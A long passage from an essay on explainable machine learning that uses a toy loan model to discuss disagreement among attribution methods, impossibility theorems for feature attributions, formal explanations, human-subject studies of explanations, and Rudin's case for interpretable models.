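Averaging the explanations of several good models gives a steadier result, but the average may not describe any of them. For example, a record-only model, 0.1 + 0.7·R, could be added to the two loan models that agree on every real applicant. For the approved applicant, the three models' average Shapley values are 0.37 for income and 0.33 for the record. If the lender uses the record-only model, a letter with these averages would put income first, although that model does not use income.

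Because Shapley values are linear, the average is exactly right if the lender also averages the three models' scores and uses the result for its decisions. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) supports this approach. In its experiments, explanations agreed more closely between ensembles of models than between single models. Averaging different methods has no such justification, because they measure different quantities. The mean of a slope of 0.6 and a Shapley value of 0.4 is 0.5, which is neither a slope nor a Shapley value.

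*Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) shows that averaging across models can hide a good model that ranks features differently. Laberge and colleagues trained five networks on artificial data in which two features played identical roles. Four networks ranked the second feature above the first, and so did the averages, but the network that reversed the order had the second-lowest test error. They would therefore state only what holds for all good models and leave the other features unranked. For the three loan models, this leaves only the statement that tenure matters no more than income or the record. This caution is sensible for someone studying borrowers, but a refused applicant has been judged by one particular model, so the rankings from other models are not relevant to that decision.

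A lender could also train the model so that its explainers agree, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. This changes the model being explained, and it makes agreement weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful, because the model was trained to produce that agreement.

### Reporting the uncertainty

Hwang and colleagues would replace the single SHAP result with a summary of several runs. Apicella and colleagues would report any average over models with its standard deviation, or with how often each feature reaches the top of the list. For global explanations, Kim and colleagues add confidence intervals to the coefficients of their linear surrogate. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they do not account for SHAP having chosen the features first. *But Are You Sure?* (Marx and colleagues, 2022) constructs a set of explanations that contains, with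 high probability, the explanation of the unknown process that generated the data, so it again describes that process rather than the lender's model.

Reporting the spread is more honest than reporting one run, but the spread reflects only what the analyst varied. An exact Shapley value for the loan model is the same on every run, so rerunning the calculation doesn't show how much the value depends on the baseline. Repetition is also slow. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor to produce one set of SHAP explanations for 9,000 borrowers, so five sets would take about five days.

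Readers may not welcome being shown conflicting explanations. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), learning-science experts' trust dropped considerably when two models gave very different explanations for the same student. They were more forgiving when the same conflicting information came from human teaching assistants. Some loss of trust is surely appropriate when an explanation depends on the random seed.

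### Choosing by purpose

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also argue that the purpose of an explanation determines whether it should be stable when the model is not. Someone debugging an image classifier needs to see every influence on the output, including background noise that matters in one picture but not the next. Someone who wants to understand the subject being modelled needs the features the model uses consistently, and can ignore the noise.

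Choosing by purpose seems the best of the answers, because it settles which quantity to calculate before anyone compares results. A refused applicant who asks what would have changed the decision needs the effect of changing each feature in the model that made it, even if that effect varies abruptly between applicants. A researcher studying repayment can use the consensus of many models. Two methods that aim at the same quantity can still differ because one is inaccurate, and then only a more accurate calculation will help. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* also warns that agreement between two methods does not prove that both are right.

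A model's owner can influence what explanations show by choosing how they are produced. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) addresses this concern for counterfactuals. A lender that commits to a method, a baseline and a number of runs before seeing any results has less room to pick the reasons it prefers.

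## What cannot be guaranteed

Even if a lender commits to one method in advance, the method's output may not answer the applicant's question. Three theorems show that popular explanations cannot answer certain questions, even when the software computes the explanations exactly. None of the three applies to the small loan model, because its features take only two values. Most real models have features that vary continuously, such as income or age, so the theorems are more likely to apply to them.

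### No better than a guess

An applicant who sees a positive attribution for income will probably conclude that a higher income would raise the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can be no better than a guess. The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the score minus the average score over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from the baseline to the input.

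Two models that use only income show the problem. Let x be income as a share of the highest income in the lender's files, with past applicants spread evenly between 0 and 1. One model's score is x² and the other's is (1 − x)². Both models give an applicant with x = 0.5 a score of 0.25, and both average one third over all applicants, so income's attribution has to be 0.25 − 0.33 = −0.08 in both. Yet a slightly higher income raises the first score and lowers the second.

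The general proof is similar. It allows any behaviour of the model near the applicant and any number for the attribution, and it assumes the model ignores all features but one. That feature's attribution is then the applicant's score minus the average score. Changing the model's scores only for cases further from the applicant shifts the average without affecting the behaviour nearby, so some such change produces the chosen number.

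This argument holds only if the feature can take a range of values around the applicant's own and the baseline includes some values outside that range. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to contain the bent functions, as neural networks of moderate size are. The argument does not apply to linear models, which cannot represent those functions, and such questions can be answered from their attributions.

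"No better than a guess" has a precise meaning here. Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether a model's score rises or falls with income. By the theorem, the worst-case probability of recognising a rising model and the worst-case probability of recognising a falling one add up to at most 1. A coin toss already achieves a sum of 1, with a probability of 0.5 for each.

A worst-case result doesn't show how well attributions work on models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image collections. For 20 test cases per dataset, they raised and lowered single features by up to 10 percent of their range. They then tested whether the attributions could be used to predict which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the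 feature.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain slopes, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, presumably because they describe the model near the input, where both questions apply. On images, every method was close to guessing, but a single pixel usually has so little effect that this may be weak evidence about larger regions. LIME is still not a safe alternative. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) finds that neither LIME nor local Shapley values reliably detect locally important features, even with exact computation and independent features.

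### Learning which function the model is

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) treats an explanation as evidence about which function the model is. The reader starts with a class of possible functions and keeps those that give the applicant the observed prediction. The reader then uses the explanation to rule out any function that would have received a different one. The explanation is informative if this makes the set of remaining functions strictly less complex.

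Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. To calculate it, one draws n random inputs, labels each +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and finds the function in the set that best matches the labels. The match is the average product of label and output, and the complexity is the average best match over many draws. For outputs between −1 and 1, a set that can fit any labels has complexity 1, and a set with only one function has complexity 0.

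In the loan example, code approval as +1 and refusal as −1. Suppose a reader knows that the decision depends only on income and record, that the four combinations are equally common, and that an applicant with sufficient income and a good record was approved. Draw one random applicant (n = 1) and assign a label of +1 or −1 by coin flip. With probability 0.75, the decision for that applicant's combination is still unknown, so some remaining function matches the label, for a match of 1. Otherwise the decision is known and agrees with the label half the time, for an average match of 0. The complexity is therefore 0.75. The explanation "with insufficient income, we would have refused" settles a second combination and lowers the complexity to 0.5, so it is informative. "We approved you because your score reached 0.5" is perfectly faithful but leaves the complexity at 0.75.

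With continuous features, fixing the function's value at one more point no longer helps. A random sample almost never includes that exact point, and a flexible function can take the fixed value there and still fit every label in the sample. The next table gives the main results.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model could be |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes at the input | any differentiable function | a function with limited slopes that change slowly |
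| SHAP values | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | a tree of any depth |
| A counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |
| The closest possible counterfactual | | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The result for SHAP is the most surprising, because SHAP values depend on the model's scores far from the applicant. It holds because the version that KernelSHAP estimates uses only the overall average and the scores of inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. Randomly drawn inputs with continuous features almost never share a value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can therefore put each of these inputs in its own tiny leaf, with any label, while the rest of the tree produces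 the required SHAP values. An anchor with 95 percent precision doesn't rule out such a tree either, because the tiny leaves can fall within the 5 percent of exceptions it allows.

An anchor without exceptions remains informative because it describes a whole region in which every input gets the same decision. The closest possible counterfactual also describes a whole region, since no input nearer to the applicant can change the decision. The search methods used in practice, including the trained agents, find a nearby counterfactual but don't prove that it is the closest. A developer can also restore informativeness by guaranteeing that the explanation changes only slowly within a stated distance of the input. Slopes are not informative on their own, but with this guarantee they become informative for all differentiable functions of limited steepness.

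Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations in their current form are unsuitable for auditing and other high-risk uses, including under the European Union's AI Act, unless the developer shows that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. I think this goes a little far. An uninformative counterfactual reveals nothing about how the model treats other people, but it still shows one application that would succeed, which may be all a refused applicant wants to know.

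The positive results are also weaker than they sound. For example, a lender's tree ensemble is equivalent to a single tree of limited but possibly enormous depth. SHAP values count as informative for it even if they reduce the complexity only negligibly. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not yet measure how much an explanation reveals.

### Advice that has to jump

Applicants can also read an attribution as advice, with a positive number meaning "raise this feature" and a negative one "lower it". In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) call a method recourse sensitive if it points towards a successful change whenever one is within the applicant's reach. They also want the attribution to be continuous, so that it never jumps between nearly identical applicants. They prove that for some continuous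 models, no method can meet both conditions.

An example with one feature shows why. A lender's score is a U-shaped curve of the amount requested. The lender approves unsecured loans of up to 10,000 and loans of 20,000 or more secured by a house, and refuses everything in between. Applicants can change their request by at most 8,000.

| Amount requested | Asking for less | Asking for more | Attribution of the amount |
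|---|---|---|---|
| above 10,000 and below 12,000 | works | out of reach | must be negative |
| 12,000 to 18,000 | works | works | either sign, but not 0 |
| above 18,000 and below 20,000 | out of reach | works | must be positive |

If a continuous attribution is negative at 12,000 and positive at 18,000, it must be zero somewhere in between. An applicant at that point could get approved by asking for either less or more, but the explanation suggests neither. If the lender instead always suggests the nearest approved amount, the advice jumps at 15,000. Someone who asks for 14,900 is advised to ask for 4,900 less, and someone who asks for 15,100 is advised to ask for 4,900 more.

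The theorem assumes only that there is a limit to how far applicants can move, that the feature's range is longer than that limit, and that what applicants gain depends only on the model's outputs. It shows only that problematic models exist, but they can be as simple as a quadratic curve.

Fokkema and colleagues also built a checker for profile pictures that accepts a picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP and three gradient methods each gave every pixel the same value. Changing all the pixels equally would leave the contrast unchanged and the picture still rejected, although darkening the background would have been enough to get it accepted.

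The conflict disappears if the approved applications form a convex region, meaning that every point on a straight line between two approved applications is also approved. The nearest approved application is then unique and changes smoothly as the applicant's figures change. Linear models satisfy this condition, but most complex models will not. A lender can also avoid the conflict by listing every option, such as "ask for at most 10,000 or at least 20,000". If the lender has to give a single piece of advice, Fokkema and colleagues would give up continuity first. This seems right, because the applicants at 14,900 and 15,100 are no worse off for receiving different advice when each one's advice works.

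### Proving that some features are enough

Formal explanations come with a proof. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) defines an abductive explanation as a minimal set of the input's feature values that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take within their ranges. The set is minimal, as in Huang and Marques-Silva's test of relevance, if dropping any one value would break the guarantee.

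The usual algorithm checks one feature at a time to see whether it can be left free to vary. For the approved applicant with sufficient income, a clean record and long tenure, it first lets tenure vary. The score stays at 0.8, so tenure is unnecessary. If income also varies, the score can fall to 0.2, so income has to stay fixed. If the record varies instead, the score can fall to 0.3, so the record has to stay fixed too. The explanation is therefore sufficient income and a clean record.

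An input can have several abductive explanations. For an applicant with insufficient income and a blemished record, either alone guarantees refusal. The explanations can also differ in length. If a lender approved anyone with long tenure, and anyone with both sufficient income and a clean record, then for an applicant with all three, tenure alone would be one minimal explanation, and income and record together would be another. An algorithm that frees tenure first finds only the longer one.

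Checking such a guarantee is easy for a single decision tree, but for a neural network each check is an NP-complete problem, as *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) points out, so no known method is fast for every network. The paper proposes finding an explanation for a smaller, simplified network built so that the guarantee also holds for the original. This explanation may include features that the original network does not need.

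*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many features at once. Checking each feature separately cannot justify this, because freeing two features together may change the prediction even if freeing either one alone would not. For example, if a lender accepts anyone with sufficient income or a clean record, an applicant with both would be rejected only after losing both. FAME calculates a limit on how far each feature could push the network towards another class, and frees a group only if the combined limits cannot change the prediction. For a small network that classifies traffic signs, it found explanations averaging 322 features in 7.4 seconds, compared with 338 features in 185 seconds for VeriX+, an exact method.

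Exact methods ran out of time or memory on a deeper network with five convolutional layers, built for small photographs. FAME finished and freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels.

The largest network that De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban tested in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) has 230,000 activations (the outputs of its internal units) and 17.2 million parameters. With a limit of 60 seconds per check, a standard explanation of a small photograph took over seven hours and contained 731 features on average. None of the checks found an exception, so every feature was included only because its check timed out, and many may have been unnecessary.

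De Palma and colleagues instead propose labelling such features "unknown" and letting them vary in later checks, which makes exceptions easier to find. Their method took under two hours per photograph. It found exceptions for 467 features and left 266 unknown.

These guarantees are narrower than the one for the loan. Tenure could take any value, but the 476 pixels that FAME freed could each change by at most 2/255 of the brightness scale. A list of the other 548 pixels explains little, especially when it is valid only if the freed pixels hardly change. A lender's model with a few dozen features would need far fewer checks, and the resulting list would be short enough for people to read.

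Even then, a guarantee that requires an income of exactly 43,210 covers almost nobody else, so it is less informative than an anchor that covers a range of incomes. Some formal methods do produce ranges. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025), for example, describes regions by inequalities between features.

### Asking the model directly

All three theorems limit what people can conclude from an explanation, but not what they can learn by running the model. A lender can check a counterfactual with a single run, and eight runs are enough to answer every question about the loan model's decisions. An attribution can still help by suggesting which changes to try first.

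Bilodeau and colleagues prove that random queries can reliably detect whether a model is sensitive to a continuous feature, provided that the model's score cannot change faster than a known rate. Suppose a 5 percent change in a feature can move the score by at most 5 points out of 100, and we want to know whether such a change ever moves it by 1 point. Their formula gives a 92 percent chance of detecting this with five queries, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so if ten features can change together, a chance of over 90 percent requires roughly 20,000 queries. The scores of tree ensembles jump suddenly, so their rate of change has no such limit, and random queries can miss a narrow step no matter how many are made.

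An applicant usually has no access to the lender's model. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider users who pool the decisions and explanations they have received and check them for contradictions. For example, one applicant's refusal letter might give a rule under which another applicant, who was approved, should also have been refused. They prove lower and upper bounds on the number of queries such an audit needs, so a few letters that agree with one another may be very weak evidence that the explanations can be trusted.

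## What explanations do to people's decisions

Most people who receive an explanation read it and decide what to do, without querying the model or comparing their letter with anyone else's. Experiments with human participants have looked for three effects that are easy to confuse, though an explanation can achieve one without the others. Suppose a loan officer sees the small loan model's score and an explanation before deciding on an application. The explanation may help the officer predict what the model will decide for other applicants. It may help the officer notice when the model is wrong, for example because the blemish on the record belongs to someone with the same name. It may also help the officer and the model together judge more accurately who will repay than either would alone.

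### Choosing a classifier and spotting a shortcut

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on people in 2016, using the newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers. They also trained a second version after removing many of the misleading words by hand. On held-back newsgroup messages, the original was right 94 percent of the time and the cleaned version 88.6 percent. On 1,638 web pages about atheism and Christianity, the cleaned version did better, at 69.0 percent to the original's 57.3, so anyone who went by the usual accuracy test would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

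Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw explanations from both classifiers side by side and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Each worker saw at most six messages, with up to six highlighted words per explanation. The groups of 100 workers were good at picking the cleaned version, and did best when the explanations came from LIME and an algorithm chose messages that covered many of the important words.

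In another experiment, workers with no training in machine learning marked words that the original classifier should not use. After three rounds of marking and retraining, the new versions did much better on the web pages. Each one took just under 11 minutes of work.

In the best-known test, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Two of the predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. Before seeing explanations, ten students trusted the classifier to work well, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No control group looked at the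 photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change, though probably not most of it.

These tasks suited explanations unusually well. People were asked about the model, its shortcut was visible in the explanation, and everyone knew that snow in a picture does not make the animal a wolf.

### Easier to predict, no easier to correct

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested the most faithful explanation possible, the model's own formula. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. In the first three, the model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. The predictions were the same in every group except for one unusual apartment, so any difference in behaviour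 came from how the model was presented.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, following the model more closely would have helped them, because its estimates were more accurate than their own.

The formula also made some mistakes harder to catch. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first experiment, participants who could see the formula corrected this price less than participants who could not. The same happened in the second experiment, which divided the prices by ten, and in the fourth. It did not happen in the third, where participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model.

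Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message improved people's estimates, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. This fits their account, although the message also identified exactly what was unusual.

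Even a perfectly faithful explanation can fail to help someone make a decision. A loan officer who knows the formula that scores loan applications can calculate every score and still never ask whether a negative entry in an applicant's credit record is accurate.

### More agreement is not more accuracy

Many earlier studies had reported that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in nearly all of these studies, the AI was much better at the task than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1 percent of the time, the AI 87.0 percent, and people helped by the AI 74.6 percent. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand it better.

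The effect of greater trust in a model can depend on the model's accuracy. Suppose a lender's model is right about 80 of 100 applicants, and a loan officer accepts 90 percent of its correct decisions and half of its wrong ones, reversing the rest. The officer then makes 72 + 10 = 82 correct decisions. If an explanation makes the officer more trusting, so that the officer accepts 95 percent of the correct decisions and 70 percent of the wrong ones, the total is still 76 + 6 = 82. If the model were right about 90 applicants, the same increase in trust would raise the total from 86 to 88.5. A study of the second case would find that explanations help, even though the lender would get 90 correct decisions by using the model alone.

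Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged the sentiment of beer or book reviews, or answered law-school admission questions. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 percent. Adding LIME's highlights gave 88 percent, not a significant difference, and explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

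The small net effect combined two opposite ones. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations helped even when the AI was wrong. People easily spotted most of its mistakes there, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned from these mistakes to rely on the AI less.

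Because no automatic method produced reasonable explanations for the law questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for each answer, including the wrong ones, with the help of a textbook. These arguments did not come from the AI, so they could not be faithful to it, yet people who saw one for a wrong answer did worse than people who saw only the AI's confidence. In one version, participants also saw an argument for the AI's second choice when its confidence was low. They were no more accurate than those who saw only the confidence, but more of them rated the AI's help as useful (63 percent, compared with 45 percent).

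### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations keep clinicians from being misled by a bad model. In their randomised trial, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants assessed descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. The trial ran as an online survey in 13 US states, according to The Hospitalist. Each clinician saw the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of nine patients, and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Clinicians assessed the first two patients without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73 percent. They saw a model's predictions for the next six and advice from an imaginary colleague for the last.

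Some of the models were reasonably accurate, but the researchers had deliberately trained others to be biased, for example to predict a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. They randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the predictions and 226 to also see an explanation, which was a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps for biased models highlighted irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

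| Model shown | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased models harmed clinicians' diagnoses far more than the standard models improved them. Most of the harm was a loss of specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed a disease that the patient did not have. Heatmaps reduced the harm only slightly, by 2.3 points according to Healthcare Dive, which notes that the improvement was not statistically significant.

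Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team meant the heatmaps to be obvious and expected clinicians to notice that something was wrong with the models. Clinicians may have failed to notice because nearly 67 percent of them did not know that models can be systematically biased. The researchers also suggest that clinicians need more training with such explanations, and that text might work better than images.

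A heatmap also leaves most of the reasoning to the reader. A clinician who sees a highlighted bone has to infer that the model is responding to age, realise that age is a poor guide to this diagnosis, set the prediction aside and start again from the symptoms. The students in the husky experiment had an easier task because Ribeiro and colleagues asked them directly how the classifier worked, whereas the clinicians had to diagnose a patient.

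The trial may understate what experienced users could do, since the participants were younger than average and each saw only six patients with AI. But specialists have not gained much from such images either. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5 percent of the time, compared with 87.7 percent with an AI's prediction and 88.5 percent with the prediction and a map of the important pixels. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

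Trials that give participants only correct advice cannot reveal this kind of harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but all its advice was correct, so trusting it more could only help.

### Effect sizes across many experiments

A meta-analysis by Haag (2024) of task performance with different kinds of decision support found similar results. On average, people do better with an explained prediction than with no help, but the explanation adds little to the prediction alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias report larger gains, and the type of explanation makes no significant difference.

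The largest recent analysis covers generative AI, such as language models, and leaves out simple predictive models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and extract 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. They report Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups. The table compares their results with those of their 2024 analysis, which mostly covered older kinds of AI.

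| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 puts the average person with AI ahead of about 70 percent of people without it. The negative figures mean that the person or the AI, whichever was better alone, usually outperformed the two together. This comparison uses only 171 of the effect sizes, because few experiments also tested the AI alone.

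In the 2026 analysis, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This is the most favorable recent result for explanations, but Vaccaro and colleagues call the comparison exploratory and do not treat it as causal. Experiments with explanations may differ from those without in many other ways. The calculation for the 90-percent model also predicts a larger gain if explanations merely make people more willing to follow a strong AI.

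Whether explanations help people work with image classifiers seems to depend on the task. *How explainable AI affects human performance* reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a classifier. The maps sometimes helped, but often had no effect or made performance worse. Benefits were less common when people had to judge the image than when they had to judge the AI, which matches the difference between the wolf experiment and the clinical trial.

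*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments to estimate how much more accurate people could have been with explanations that helped them make full use of the text in front of them. The potential gain over seeing only the AI's prediction was roughly 10 percent for detecting deceptive texts and 15 percent for judging sentiment. In the deception experiment, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions, so the disappointing averages do not apply to every task.

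### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they stand to gain. If reading the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many will accept the AI's answer without checking it. The paper tests this in five studies with 731 people, who had to pick which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. The studies measured over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted.

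In some conditions, the AI's path appeared as a highlighted line, which crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The line made no clear difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50, because following a line is much easier than solving a maze that large. Checking the same path written out as directions ("left, up, right") was hard work, and people accepted wrong answers about as often as with no explanation.

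Making the error obvious reduced over-reliance the most. It fell to zero when the line turned blue after crossing a wall, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

The maze results show that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but a maze is an especially favourable case because a path that crosses no wall proves that the exit is right, however it was produced. The AI was simulated, so the path could be useful without being faithful to any model's reasoning. By contrast, an attribution of −0.5 for a repayment record does not prove that the applicant will default, even if it describes the loan model perfectly.

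The effects also vary between users. In the 2026 meta-analysis, crowdworkers, who supply much of the field's evidence, tended to benefit less from AI than other participants. *Imperfections of XAI* (2025), a study of 136 people, found that incorrect explanations changed how much people relied on the AI, and that the effect of an explanation's format depended on a person's cognitive style. Knowing the subject is not enough alone, since the clinicians in the JAMA trial knew far more about pneumonia than about how a model can go wrong.

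The most useful explanation for a loan officer may be one that identifies a fact worth checking. If the explanation is "Refused because of a missed payment in March", the officer can make one phone call and find out whether the payment belongs to someone else. The attribution of −0.5 refers to the same record but does not identify a payment to check.

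## Should high-stakes decisions rest on explained black boxes?

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions in credit, medicine and criminal justice should rest on models simple enough to read, and that explaining a black box afterwards is a poor substitute. With a readable model, a loan officer could trace a refusal to a missed payment without an explainer.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Surrogates can be unreliable, and even a correct explanation can leave out too much. In one of Rudin's examples, the map of the pixels in a photograph that count as evidence for a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map for a transverse flute, so neither map shows why a network would classify the photograph as a husky rather than a flute.

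Rudin also points out that judges often have to combine a risk score with information it leaves out. COMPAS, the proprietary re-arrest score, does not take into account the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries per defendant. If 1 percent of entries contain typing errors, about 73 percent of defendants will have at least one error, and a judge who can't see the calculation can't tell whether the error changed the score.

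Rudin compares COMPAS with a model that has just three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar rates of true and false positives. An algorithm called CORELS found the rules by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ · (number of rules)

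With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces error by at least one percentage point. CORELS took under a minute to find the best possible list for this data.

A defendant can read the three rules and object to them, for example because being a 19-year-old man is enough for a prediction of arrest. But Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand, and that its documentation suggests people could read it too if its owner published it. The comparison with COMPAS is therefore better evidence against secret models than against complex ones.

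The more general argument relies on the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict about equally well. Because data are finite, this set often contains many different models, and Rudin argues that a large and varied set probably includes a simple one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that noisy data tend to allow more good models, which researchers have proved for specific cases. If so, loan repayment and re-arrest are promising places to look for simple models, because both depend on many things that are not in the data.

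In the earlier example, where sufficient income and a clean record always coincided, the income-only and record-only models matched the full loan formula for every past applicant. Both are simpler than the formula, but the income-only model would approve a new applicant with sufficient income and a blemished record, while the record-only model would refuse the same person. Rudin sees the freedom to choose between such models as an advantage, because an expert can pick the one that makes the most sense. The lender can't make that choice from the data alone, but if the models are readable, it can see how they differ.

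### What readability costs in accuracy

The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a leading candidate for a readable model when the data is a table of meaningful features. It learns a separate curve for each feature and terms for some pairs of features, then sums the results, so a reader can look up what each value contributed. The loan formula has the same structure, with one pair of features.

EBMs perform nearly as well as boosted trees, which for years were the standard black box for tabular data. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares them by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. On 24 real datasets, the average AUC was 0.9094 for LightGBM, a boosted-tree library, and 0.9080 for EBMs. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025)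 also found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on tabular data.

But boosted trees are no longer the most accurate models for tables. On the first leaderboard of *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of tabular prediction, LightGBM came third. By October 2026, pretrained models held all top ten places. These models learn from many other tables, often artificial ones, and then use a new dataset's rows as examples. *TabAbax* (2026) gives the October ratings for 99 methods on 51 datasets. The ratings work like chess ratings. According to *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), a lead of 400 points means about a 91 percent chance of predicting better on a dataset. The third column below follows from the ratings.

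| Method | Rating | Chance of beating the EBM on a dataset | Average gap to the best method on each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained) | 1,957 | 98% | 4.4% |
| LightGBM | 1,411 | 71% | 17.1% |
| EBM | 1,254 | – | 20.6% |
| Linear model | 988 | 18% | 33.8% |

The chances of winning exaggerate the differences between methods, because even a tiny lead counts as a win. The last column measures the gap in prediction error. If an EBM had an AUC of 0.90, a gap of 20 percent would put the best method at about 0.92. That difference is small, but it could matter to a lender with a million applicants. Every entry in the table except Kumo-Tabular combines several tuned versions of a method. A single tuned EBM, which is easier to read than a combination, had a rating of 1,220.

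Rudin's claim therefore holds up well against boosted trees and less well against the best pretrained models. Even an accurate EBM may not be readable at a glance. In the comparison on 24 datasets, EBMs had an average complexity of 2,278 on the paper's own measure. The paper's more compact models had average AUCs 0.6 to 1.4 points below the leading methods on its full set of 40 datasets. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but also that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain.

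Some of the best evidence for Rudin's position comes from credit scoring. In a 2018 competition run by FICO, the American credit-scoring company, entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. One team submitted a readable additive model instead and won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the two kinds of model on this data. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) recounts an earlier case from the same company, then called Fair, Isaac. Hoadley, a researcher there, found that models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well on the test sample. Both results predate the pretrained models, so a lender can't assume that they still hold.

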